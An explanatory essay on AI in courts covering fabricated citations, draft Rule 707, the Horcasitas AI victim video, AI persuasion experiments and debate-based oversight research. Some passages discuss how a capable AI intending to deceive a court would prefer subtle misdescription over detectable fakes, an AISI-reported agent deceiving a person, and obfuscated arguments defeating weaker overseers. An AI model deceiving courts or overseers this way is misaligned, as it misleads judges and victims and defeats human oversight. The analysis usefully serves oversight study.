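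The database covers decisions in which a court discussed the AI content more than in passing. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, that were in cases settled before the court addressed them, or that a judge ignored without comment. It includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved, and many that ended in a warning. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. Self-represented people might dominate the list because they make more mistakes, more of them use chatbots, or judges explain their decisions more fully when a litigant has no lawyer.

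### Errors in judges' orders and experts' declarations

Opposing lawyers and the judge can catch a false citation in a brief, but some errors have come from the judge's own office. In July 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after the losing side's lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misdescribed rulings. Neals later said an intern had used ChatGPT.

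That same month, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order temporarily blocking a state law that restricted teaching about diversity. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) lists the errors in the original order, including a nonexistent appeal decision, invented extracts from the law and declarations by people who did not exist. Wingate acknowledged that a law clerk had used AI but called the errors clerical. On 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court disagreed, threw out the injunction he had later granted and gave the case to another judge. An Oklahoma state judge has admitted to investigators that he used ChatGPT for an order containing two fake citations.

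Fabricated material in a court order can do more damage than in a brief, because the order takes effect at once and later litigants may rely on it. But orders are usually public, and the losing side has good reason to check them.

False references have also appeared in expert evidence. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes, the state's expert on misinformation used AI to help draft his declaration, which cited academic articles that did not exist. The court excluded the declaration in January 2025. According to an account in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, his failure to verify the AI's output fatally undermined his testimony.

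In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, Anthropic's own model introduced an error into one of the company's filings. Music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and an Anthropic employee gave a declaration about how large a sample of Claude's records the company should hand over. One of Anthropic's lawyers used Claude to write a citation to a real journal article, and Claude got the title and authors wrong. Her firm, Latham & Watkins, called this "an embarrassing and unintentional mistake", according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026). In May 2025 the magistrate judge struck out the paragraph that relied on the article and treated the error as damaging the whole declaration's credibility.

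This error is easy to overinterpret. Although Claude inserted a false statement into evidence about its own records, in a suit against its developer, the error looks the same as those that chatbots make for everybody else. It gave a real article the wrong title, which did nothing to help Anthropic.

### Why these errors usually come to light

A false citation tells the reader where to look for the proof that it is false. How long this takes depends on the error. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 documented errors by LawDistrict, a legal documents company:

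| Error | Share | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 53% | Search for its name or number |
| The case is real but the description is wrong | 26% | Read the decision and understand it |
| The quotation is false | 20% | Search the text of the decision |

These shares cover only the errors that people caught. Nonexistent cases are the easiest to catch, so they probably make up a smaller share of all the errors that reach courts. Subtle misreadings of real cases are more likely to go unnoticed, partly because lawyers have always disagreed about what cases mean.

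In the hallucination cases, someone carelessly trusted a tool and signed its output without reading it. None of these courts found that an AI system had invented a source in order to win. Some of the lawyers did turn to deception to hide their mistake once they were in trouble. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that cost the lawyers' side about $110,000, the judge found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they had supported was a cover-up.

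The cases are therefore little evidence of whether a capable system would try to mislead a court, but they are better evidence of what would happen if one did. Busy lawyers, experts and judges' staff have all passed on fluent text without checking it, so a misleading document would have a fair chance of getting through on the first reading. A system that intended to mislead would have good reason to avoid made-up cases, because they are easy to expose. It would do better to describe a real case slightly wrongly, or to make a technical claim that only an expert could test. If hallucinated citations disappeared, that would be evidence of better tools or more careful lawyers, but not that deliberate distortion was rare.

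### Analysis that nobody can look up

Suppose the water company offers an AI reconstruction of the night of the poisoning. It shows the agent ordering the normal dose while a faulty valve on a bypass pipe lets extra chemical into the water. If the court believes the reconstruction, it will find that the agent did not cause the illnesses, and the 400 victims will have to bring a new case against the valve's maker.

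The reconstruction might fit all the measurements and still be wrong. Let P be the chemical the pump adds each hour, L the chemical that leaks through the valve each hour, and F the flow of water. The concentration in the pipes is

c = (P + L) / F

The plant sends out 100,000 litres of water an hour, and the pump normally adds 300 grams of chemical, which gives 3 milligrams per litre. The health department's samples from that night show 15. The victims say the agent ordered five times the normal dose:

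(1,500 g + 0 g) / 100,000 litres = 15 mg per litre

The company's reconstruction assumes a normal dose and a large leak:

(300 g + 1,200 g) / 100,000 litres = 15 mg per litre

Both accounts match the samples perfectly. The same amount of chemical left the tank in each, so the supplier's invoices cannot show which is right. The company can truthfully tell the jury that its reconstruction agrees with the data, but that is not evidence against the victims' account, because somebody chose the size of the leak to make the reconstruction fit.

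Measuring the leak or the pump would help. An engineer could test the valve fully open in a laboratory. If it lets through at most 200 grams an hour under the plant's pressure, the concentration could not have exceeded 5 milligrams per litre with a normal dose, and the reconstruction is wrong. A separate meter on the pump, if the plant had one, could also settle the matter. Unlike a search for a case name, both checks require access to the equipment and somebody who knows what to measure.

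#### The 3M expert

A lawsuit over a 2020 explosion at a Houston factory shows how AI can enter expert analysis. 3M, one of the defendants, hired an engineer to report on whether it had met the expected standard of care. The other side received 14,000 pages of documents the day before questioning him. Their lawyer, Will Moye, scanned the pages with Claude and found five that pointed to the use of ChatGPT. During the questioning, the engineer produced about 350 pages of his conversations with ChatGPT, although the court had not ordered him to.

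An expert witness in a case against 3M gave an AI requests that included "show how 3M is 0% at fault", according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). The claimants' lawyers called him to testify themselves and told the jury that AI had written 90 percent of his report. The jury awarded $61.5 million and put 30 percent of the fault on 3M.

Unlike in the hallucination cases, the expert here asked for a conclusion and got an argument for it. Experts could always do this without AI, but a human assistant might have objected to the request, or at least remembered it. A one-sided request doesn't prove that the answer was wrong, and we can't tell from the verdict how much the chat history mattered, since the jurors heard a great deal of other evidence. Still, the chat history was unusually good evidence of how the expert reached his opinion, and his opponents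 nearly missed it.

### Draft Rule 707

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, before admitting an expert's testimony, the judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. If the expert relied on AI, the judge examines that too.

Judges have checked AI-assisted expert analysis reasonably well under existing law. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal judge excluded an expert who valued patents with software whose scores he could not explain. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York state court case, an expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. The court entered the same question into Copilot several times and got a different figure each time. By contrast, in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight*, a federal court accepted an engineer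 who had finished his own analysis of a tool's design before asking ChatGPT to confirm it.

The gap appears when nobody offers the AI output as an expert's opinion. A technician at the water plant could testify that he typed in the data and printed the reconstruction. He may not know whether it is reliable, and Rule 702 does not clearly apply to him. Such output now usually needs only to be relevant and authentic, according to The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). The reconstruction is authentic if the program produced it, even if it is wrong.

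The committee behind the federal evidence rules published draft Rule 707 in August 2025 to close the gap. If a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, the evidence would have to meet Rule 702's requirements whenever a witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers.

#### Objections and the 2026 redraft

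Of 59 public comments, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) objects that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony, because it seems to invite parties to do without an expert. Other critics thought it would exclude too much evidence. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports a lawyers' association's worry that ordinary surveillance footage and location data would face the stricter test. It also reports the concern that only rich litigants could afford the necessary experts. Written testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected for a January hearing called for a standard designed for machines, instead of one written for human experts that judges must adapt. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant,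 according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

The redundancy objection is probably right about careful judges, who might already require an expert before letting the jury see the company's reconstruction. But victims whose judge reads the present rules literally wouldn't have that protection. The objection about surveillance footage seems weaker, because the draft covered only output that amounts to an expert opinion. A program's conclusion that a valve failed needs an expert, even though a recording of the valve doesn't.

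The redraft that Furman reported in May 2026 replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, and the other side would have to receive fair notice. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find the result unreliable, though studies showing a low error rate could overcome this.

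The new wording addresses WLF's complaint better than it addresses the one about cost. It would also apply to the victims, who would normally need an expert if they used AI to estimate how many of the town's 500 patients fell ill from the water. If the expert charged $60,000, 400 victims suing together would pay $150 each, but a victim suing alone would have to pay all of it.

The committee decided to study the redraft further instead of publishing it. Baker Botts reports that speakers at the committee's October 2026 panels had trouble separating "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Like the deepfake rule, Rule 707 remains a draft.

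Even if it took effect, the company might avoid it by offering its reconstruction as an illustration of a witness's testimony instead of as evidence. In an article excerpted in the evidence committee's papers, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney expect that courts will often allow AI animations on this basis, because the test for an illustration does not depend on how it was made. Jurors who have watched an animation of chemical pouring through a broken valve may forget that it was shown as an illustration and not as evidence.

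### Questions about the valve reconstruction

The draft note to Rule 707 suggests several lines of inquiry, and the cases above suggest more. An expert for the victims should ask at least these questions:

1. **What did the company ask the system to do?** "Find the cause" and "show that the valve failed" are different requests. A Connecticut magistrate judge has ordered an expert to disclose her AI prompts as part of her methodology, in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, but the order is on hold while another judge reviews it.
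2. **What data went in, and who chose it?** If the normal dose comes from a log that the agent could edit, the reconstruction has assumed the point in dispute.
3. **Which inputs did somebody measure, and which did the system fill in?** The size of the leak is the obvious one to check.
4. **How many times did the company run it?** Suppose the system blames the valve in only one run out of ten. If the company runs it 20 times, the chance of getting at least one such result is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. It can then offer that result without altering anything.
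5. **Can she run the same version herself?** She needs the settings and input files as well as the finished animation, and a licence if the software is proprietary.
6. **Has anyone independent tested it on similar accidents with known causes?** A good record on burst pipes says little about chemical dosing.
7. **Could it be right for the wrong reason?** One image classifier learned to tell huskies from wolves by looking for snow. An accident model might blame valves because most of the reports in its training data did.
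8. **What happens if she gives it the victims' explanation?** If an excessive dose fits the data equally well, the reconstruction has not ruled it out.
9. **What does it predict that nobody used to build it?** A large leak might have left corrosion on the valve or an unusual reading further down the pipe.

The company may refuse some of these requests by claiming trade secrecy. Refusing would make it hard to satisfy draft Rule 707, but under the current rules the victims may have to persuade a judge that they need the information.

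### The cost of checking

AI makes documents much faster to produce than to check. Confirming that 30 cited cases exist might take half an hour. Reading them all to see whether they support the argument could take ten hours, and testing the valve reconstruction could take weeks. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that false citations waste the other side's time and money as well as the court's.

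Present fines may not be enough to change this. The median was $3,000 among US lawyers in the database for whom Vaquill AI found a dollar figure. For a lawyer who saves $1,200 worth of work by not checking, a $3,000 fine is a deterrent only if he expects at least a 40 percent chance of paying it. Damage to his reputation may worry him more, and some courts go beyond fines. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. It added that they might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised promptly.

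Cheaper drafting should also lead to more filings, but we can't tell from hallucination counts whether it has, or how many of the extra filings have merit. Some are presumably from people with good claims who could not previously afford to bring them. A water-plant victim with $2,000 in medical bills would struggle to find a lawyer to sue for that amount. A chatbot can help her work out which court to use, organize her records and write a readable complaint. Even if the complaint contains a bad citation, filing it may make the system more accurate than leaving a good claim unfiled.

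AI can also reduce the work of checking. Moye's quick scan of 14,000 pages is an example, since a small legal team might not have found those five pages in a day. Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker, and a court could run something similar on every filing it receives. This works well for citations because the checker can compare them with real decisions. A program that reviews the valve reconstruction has no comparable record to check against, and it may make the same mistakes as the program that produced the reconstruction.

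Courts could also shift some of the work of checking back to whoever produced the document. Rule 11 of the federal civil rules already makes people who sign a filing responsible for checking it. Baker Botts reports that papers for an October 2026 meeting of the civil rules committee recommended against adding a special certificate for AI, on the ground that judges already have the powers they need. A certificate might not add much anyway, because someone who signs a brief without reading it can sign a certificate the same way. Requiring a working link to every cited decision, and the prompts and input files for every AI reconstruction, would be more useful to the person who has to check them.

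## Weighing AI persuasion of judges and juries

Even if every exhibit in the water-plant case is genuine and every cited decision exists, the company can influence how the fact-finder weighs the evidence and win a case it should lose. It can choose which true facts to show. If its engineers inspected the bypass valve 20 times and found a small leak three times, it can offer the three reports of a leak and leave out the other 17. It can also argue better than the victims' lawyers, giving the jurors a simple story about a leaking valve and answering objections before anyone raises them. Or it can stir emotion, perhaps with a film about the 60 employees who will lose their jobs if the plant closes.

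Lawyers searched documents for useful evidence and tested arguments on mock juries long before AI, but AI makes it cheaper to do both thoroughly. A model can search a million pages for the few that help a client's case, write 50 versions of a closing speech and try them on thousands of simulated jurors, although real jurors may react differently.

### The AI video in State v. Horcasitas

The clearest courtroom example so far involves emotion and came from a grieving family. In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, an army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation at a red light in Chandler, Arizona. AI played no part in the killing. A court threw out the first jury's guilty verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter (Brown, 2026, *AI gave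 manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*).

At the sentencing hearing on 1 May 2025, friends and relatives described Pelkey and their loss, and his brother read out something Pelkey had written. Then his sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey addressed the court in an imitation of his voice. KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) recounts that the likeness disclosed at the start that it was a version of him "recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness. The video also included real footage of Pelkey.

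Wales wrote the script herself. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway the judge. KVIA reported that the defence lawyer, Jason Lamm, said nobody had told him in advance that the family would use AI.

Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI." Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026) quotes more of his remarks from the appeal court's opinion. Lang called the video genuine, thought its "obvious forgiveness" matched what he had heard about Pelkey's character, and noted that he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. He then imposed 10.5 years, which was the standard term for the offence and also the longest available, because the prosecution had not alleged any aggravating factors. The defence had asked for seven years and the prosecution for nine.

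Horcasitas appealed the same day, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals docket for *State v. Horcasitas* (2026). His lawyers argued that the likeness gave imagined statements an authority they did not deserve. The state replied that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and its content was consistent with what he had written. The state and the family also argued that the video clearly credited Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

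On 30 September 2026 three appeal judges upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. Lamm had not objected at the hearing, so the judges could intervene only for "fundamental error" under Arizona law. Courts may consider more information at sentencing than at trial, but it must still meet a minimum standard of reliability. The judges decided that the AI-generated parts of the video did not meet that standard, but they allowed the genuine footage. They compared the video with photographs from an earlier case, *State v. Rose*, that showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to being unfair, but they at least showed something that had happened.

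The judges objected mainly that the video presented Wales's beliefs about her brother as his own words. They wrote that it removed the "interpretive distance" between the two and that "No disclaimer could cure that error." Prosecutors have since taken the case to the Arizona Supreme Court, KJZZ reported on 30 October. If the ruling stands, Lang will sentence Horcasitas again, and Wales plans to read the same script aloud.

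It is hard to tell how the video affected the sentence. It expressed forgiveness, which would normally help a defendant, yet Lang imposed a longer sentence than the prosecution wanted. The forgiveness may have softened an even harsher view, though the law did not allow a longer sentence. Or seeing Pelkey speak may have made his death feel worse. CBS News' *Man murdered in 2021 "speaks" at killer's sentencing hearing* (2025) reports that Lang had also received nearly 50 letters from friends and family, and Wales says Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once. The appeal judges said they could not tell exactly how the video had entered his reasoning, but they had no doubt that it "played a role".

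Since Wales may lawfully read the same words aloud, the ruling is mostly about the form in which the court received them. A video may affect a judge even when it is labeled as artificial. The same may be true of jurors who watch the water company's animation of the leaking valve. But the ruling covers victim statements at sentencing in one state, so a trial court elsewhere could easily treat the animation differently.

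### What the persuasion experiments measured

A human wrote the video's words, so *Horcasitas* provides little evidence about how well AI systems argue. The largest experiments on that question involve politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

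Making a model larger or letting it tailor its arguments to the individual mattered less than many people had feared. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's persuasive effect by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent. These increases are relative, so if an ordinary model moved opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51 percent increase would mean a shift of about 12 points.

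The methods worked by getting the models to use more information, chosen to suit the argument. But when they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. A company that trained a model to win over jurors might therefore make it produce more false statements without intending to. A model could presumably be trained to persuade and penalised for errors at the same time, but the commercial reward for doing so depends on whether anyone catches the errors.

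*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and others, June 2026) describes four preregistered experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even though the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised live for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

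In a follow-up, the experts received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at important moments. The AI kept its lead, but when the researchers slowed it to human speed and limited its messages to human length, the coached experts could tie with it. Its advantage seems to have come mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly.

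Courts already ration information to some extent by limiting the length of briefs and the time for speeches, and the water company's lawyer can't answer a juror's private doubts. An advocate in court might therefore gain less from AI than the headline result implies. But these limits apply only to what the court receives. Under a 20-page limit, the company's lawyer could still spend six months using AI to find the best 20 pages out of a million.

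These participants were not jurors. They chatted by text, mostly about political opinions, without taking an oath or having to decide who should pay $50 million. No opposing advocate was there to point out the AI's errors.

### What a courtroom changes

A courtroom has several protections that an online chat lacks, but *Horcasitas* received little help from most of them until the appeal:

| Protection | How it can help | What happened in *Horcasitas* |
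|---|---|---|
| An opponent who replies | Exposes errors and supplies missing facts | The defence had no notice of the AI and did not object |
| Rules on admissibility | Keep unfair or unreliable material out | Sentencing allows more material than a trial |
| Deliberation | Lets jurors correct one another | One judge decided alone |
| Stated reasons | Reveal what influenced the decision | Lang praised the video aloud |
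| Appeal | Can undo an unfair decision | The court ordered a new sentencing 17 months later |

Lang's openness made the appeal much easier to win. If he had felt the same way and said nothing, Horcasitas would have struggled to show that the video affected the sentence. Juries in US civil cases often answer only a few questions about liability and damages, so the water company's opponents might never learn that a film about unemployed workers had changed the result.

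Judges' written reasons can also leave out what influenced their decisions. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave about 30 US federal judges an appeal in a war-crimes case. They varied whether a precedent favoured the defendant and whether he seemed sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, but the defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant, did. The judges did not mention his character in their written reasons. The sample was small and the precedent was weak, but the study is a reason not to treat a careful written opinion as proof that emotion had no influence.

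Deliberation probably does more to correct an isolated mistake than a shared one. If one juror misremembers the dose, another can correct her. If the company has persuaded nine of the twelve, the other three may give in. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found in *The American Jury* (1966) that the majority on a jury's first vote prevailed about nine times in ten. The minority may have yielded to pressure, or the evidence may have persuaded the majority first and the others later.

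Admissibility rules work best when a judge can exclude evidence before a jury sees it. When the judge is the fact-finder, she usually has to watch a video to decide whether to ignore it. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 2005) reports experiments in which judges often failed to ignore inadmissible information, though they succeeded in some types of case.

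Persuasion can also happen before the trial, when investigators and lawyers talk to witnesses. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an agent had deceived a real person during a test. This is the closest evidence so far on whether an agent could influence a witness. A night manager who came to believe that he had heard the valve leaking would be hard to expose in cross-examination, because he would not be lying.

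### When opposing parties bring out the truth

Courts rely mainly on opposing parties to correct each other. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), examines when this works. In their model, parties who care about the result hold facts that a decision-maker needs. They may leave facts out, but anything they present must be true and verifiable by the decision-maker.

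Sometimes one party is enough. Suppose the dosing agent ordered one, two, three, four or five times the normal dose, all equally likely as far as the court knows. Only the company has the log, and the more chemical the court thinks the agent ordered, the more the company pays. The company can produce the log or keep quiet, but it can't alter it. A sceptical court would reason like this:

1. If the company always kept quiet, the court would estimate the average, three times the normal dose. A company whose log shows one or two would do better to produce it.
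2. Silence therefore leaves three, four and five, which average four. A company whose log shows three would now produce it.
3. That leaves four and five, which average 4.5, so a company whose log shows four would produce it too.
4. Only a company whose log shows five has nothing to gain by producing it, and its silence gives it away.

The European presumption against a defendant who withholds evidence takes a similar approach. The reasoning works only if the court knows the company has a log, understands which way the company wants to mislead it, and is willing to draw the conclusion. Silence is much less informative if the company might honestly have lost the log. If the company can falsify the log, the court learns nothing from the fact that the company produced one.

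Now suppose the jurors are less suspicious and keep assuming three times the normal dose whenever they hear nothing. A company whose log shows five times the normal dose says nothing and pays as if it were three. Milgrom and Roberts show that competition can protect unsophisticated decision-makers like these from such mistakes if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. When both sides have the log, the victims would produce it if it showed four or five, and the company would produce it if it showed one or two. One side would therefore have both the proof and a reason to show it whenever the jurors' assumption was wrong.

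This result depends on both sides having access to the facts. If the company alone controls the log, the jurors will hear when their estimate of the harm is too high but never when it is too low. They will systematically undercount the harm, so their mistakes won't cancel out over many cases and the company will pay too little.

Having more parties in a case doesn't necessarily help. The plant's owner, the agent's developer and the supplier of the control software could have separate lawyers and still all prefer to blame the valve. Jurors would then hear three well-prepared accounts that agree, and could easily mistake a common interest for independent confirmation. But if the owner thought it could make the developer pay, it might have a reason to produce the log as evidence against the developer.

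Another reason *Horcasitas* falls outside the model is that nobody could verify what Pelkey would have said to his killer. So even a well-prepared opponent could not have proved the script wrong, and could have argued only that the court shouldn't hear it in that form.

### When one side's evidence is cheaper

Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, yet Bayesian*, reach an even more reassuring result. The jurors in their model start out biased and don't realise that each side shows them only favourable evidence. They still reach the decision they would have reached with full information, provided that both sides choose to produce evidence.

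In a simplified version of the argument, engineers can test whether the agent or the valve caused the poisoning. Each test costs $10,000, and 80 percent of honest tests point to the agent. To get one favourable result, the victims need an average of 1.25 tests, costing $12,500, while the company needs five, costing $50,000. The victims can collect favourable results for less money because the truth is on their side.

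Let A be the weight the jurors give to the agent's guilt and B the weight they give to its innocence, with any initial bias included in both. Their estimate that the agent did it is A / (A + B). If the money at stake is S and rises in proportion to that estimate, one more favourable result is worth roughly SB / (A + B)² to the victims and SA / (A + B)² to the company. Each side goes on testing until the next favourable result costs as much as it gains:

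SB / (A + B)² = victims' cost per test / 0.8

SA / (A + B)² = company's cost per test / 0.2

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

A / B = (0.8 / 0.2) × (company's cost per test / victims' cost per test)

If tests cost both sides the same, A / B is 4 and the jurors end up 80 percent sure that the agent did it, which is correct. Their initial bias doesn't affect the final estimate, because a side that starts behind gains more from each new result and so produces more of them.

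Under the formula, the correction can fail when AI lowers only the company's testing costs. Suppose the company's AI can run the tests for $2,500 each while the victims still pay $10,000. A / B falls to 1, and the jurors' estimate falls to 50 percent. The victims must show that the agent was more likely than not the cause, so they lose, even though nobody has shown the jurors a false result. If the victims get the same AI, the estimate returns to 80 percent. In this model, the gap between the two sides' tools matters more than how good the tools are.

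Unequal stakes have the same effect. If losing would cost the company twice what the victims stand to gain, perhaps because other towns would sue, the company will test for longer. A / B falls from 4 to 2, and the jurors end up about 67 percent sure. The victims still win, but they would lose a closer case.

The result doesn't apply if the company's control of the plant prevents the victims from running any tests. It also fails if test results can be fabricated. A real test is more likely to help the side that is right, but a convincing fake costs the same to make whichever side is right. If both sides could fabricate results at the same cost, A / B would be 1 whatever had happened at the plant.

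The jurors in this model respond to the number of favourable results and not to speeches, so the model may be of little use for understanding emotional appeals. The 400 victims can share the cost of testing, but one person suing over one illness probably can't. The model is therefore more encouraging for large collective cases in which both sides have access to the equipment than for an individual facing a company that owns all of it.

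### AI debates before weaker judges

AI safety researchers have tested a similar idea with AI systems as the advocates. In a debate experiment, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. The researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would let people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Without a debate, human judges got 60 percent right and weaker AI models got 48 percent. After reading a debate, the humans got 88 percent right and the models 76 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, in contrast to the loss of accuracy in Hackenburg and colleagues' one-sided conversations.

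The conditions were favourable, however. The debaters were equally capable, and both had the whole story. A tool marked quotations that really appeared in it, so the judges could trust at least part of what they read. In the water-plant case, this would be like giving the victims the company's complete records and having a neutral clerk check every quotation.

Later studies have tested less favourable conditions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with different existing beliefs to judge claims about COVID-19. Hearing two opposing AI advisers made them about 10 percentage points more accurate than hearing one adviser arguing one side. People with mainstream beliefs benefited more than sceptics did. This partly supports Froeb and Kobayashi's optimism about biased jurors, but some bias evidently remained.

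Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied oversight of AI systems by weaker supervisors. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* measures the gap between the two in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. At that gap, oversight succeeded in 51.7 percent of their debate games, compared with less than 14 percent of the time in their other three games. Even the debate result would be a poor record for a court, although the games were artificial and the exact figure depends on how the researchers set them up.

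A very long argument causes a different problem. The stronger side may present hundreds of steps containing a mistake that the honest side can't find in time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The company's reconstruction of the valve could easily become one. If it has 600 steps and the victims' expert can check five a day, she needs 120 working days to check them all, and until then she can say only that she doubts the conclusion.

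*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) proposes debate rules under which the honest side could win using about as much computation as its opponent. The proof requires that small errors in judging individual steps don't greatly change the final answer. It is a mathematical result about a carefully designed debate, and trials are much less structured.

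Obfuscation also helps the company more than the victims in a lawsuit. The victims must persuade the jury to win, and an argument too long for anyone to check will probably fail to do that. The company can win with such an argument if it leaves the jury undecided. A judge could reduce that advantage by making the company identify the few measurements on which its reconstruction depends and giving the victims time and access to test those first.

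## Setting a sanction when the finding can be distorted

Even after hearing all the evidence, the court may get the water-plant case wrong. Suppose there is only a 50 percent chance that it blames the company for an outbreak the company's agent caused. If the sanction equals the harm of $50 million, the company expects to pay $25 million per outbreak, so it will skip some precautions that are worth taking. For example, a $3 million sensor that cut the chance of an outbreak from 20 to 10 percent would prevent $5 million of harm on average but save the company only $2.5 million, less than the sensor's price.

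The standard remedy is a larger sanction. It works well, but much less so if the company can change the chance that the court blames it.

### The standard multiplier

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic idea in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A sanction S that a court imposes with probability p deters about as much as a certain payment of p × S, at least for someone who doesn't mind risk. The theory that grew from this, which Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, survey, implies that an injurer bears the whole harm h if the court sets

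S = h / p

The sanction is 1/p times the harm. For the water company, p is 0.5, so the multiplier is 2 and the sanction for $50 million in harm is $100 million. The court could award $50 million as compensation and add $50 million in punitive damages.

Becker went further and concluded that a state could save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. A fine only moves money from one person to another, while investigators and courts use up real resources.

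US courts award punitive damages for conduct they consider especially bad, rather than because the defendant had a good chance of escaping liability. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, which limits the total to roughly ten times the harm.

### Larger sanctions buy more distortion

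In Becker's model, the state alone sets the chance of catching an offender. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, lets offenders spend money to lower that chance, and finds that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, illustrates why. Cutting the chance of paying a $100,000 fine by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to the offender, and the same cut is worth $2,000 if the fine is $200,000. A larger fine therefore deters some people but gives the rest more reason to hide what they did. The money they spend on hiding it is also a cost to society, because it produces nothing anybody else wants.

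An invented model shows how much this can matter. Let e be the company's distortion effort, in units that each cost k. One unit might be a slanted reconstruction of the accident or a search through a million pages for helpful fragments. The chance that the company has to pay is

p = 0.5 / (1 + e)

With no distortion p is 50 percent, and with one unit it is 25 percent. The company chooses e to make its total burden, the expected sanction plus the spending on distortion, as small as possible:

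pS + ke

It keeps adding effort until the next unit would save less than it costs, which happens when

1 + e = √(0.5S / k)

If S is $100 million and k is $0.5 million, the right-hand side is 10, so the company buys nine units and p falls to 5 percent. The first row below shows the burden if distortion were impossible.

| Sanction | Cost per unit of distortion | Chance of paying | Expected sanction | Spent on distortion | Total burden |
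|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Impossible at any price | 50% | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| $100 million | $500,000 | 5% | $5 million | $4.5 million | $9.5 million |
| $400 million | $500,000 | 2.5% | $10 million | $9.5 million | $19.5 million |
| $100 million | $5,000 | 0.5% | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |

In the second row, an outbreak that does $50 million of harm costs the company $9.5 million. The $3 million sensor would save the company only $950,000, so the company won't buy it. Quadrupling the sanction only roughly doubles the burden, and half of the increase is spent on distortion. In the last row, AI makes distortion a hundred times cheaper, and the burden falls to about $1 million.

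A court could in principle raise the sanction until the burden reached $50 million. The sanction would have to be about $2.55 billion if distortion costs $500,000 a unit, and about $250 billion if it costs $5,000 a unit.

The larger sanction still deters more. Sanchirico points out that the burden rises with the sanction but can never exceed it, because the company can always pay the sanction instead of trying to avoid it. A small increase in the sanction raises the burden by that increase multiplied by the chance of paying, so at $100 million each extra dollar of sanction adds about five cents.

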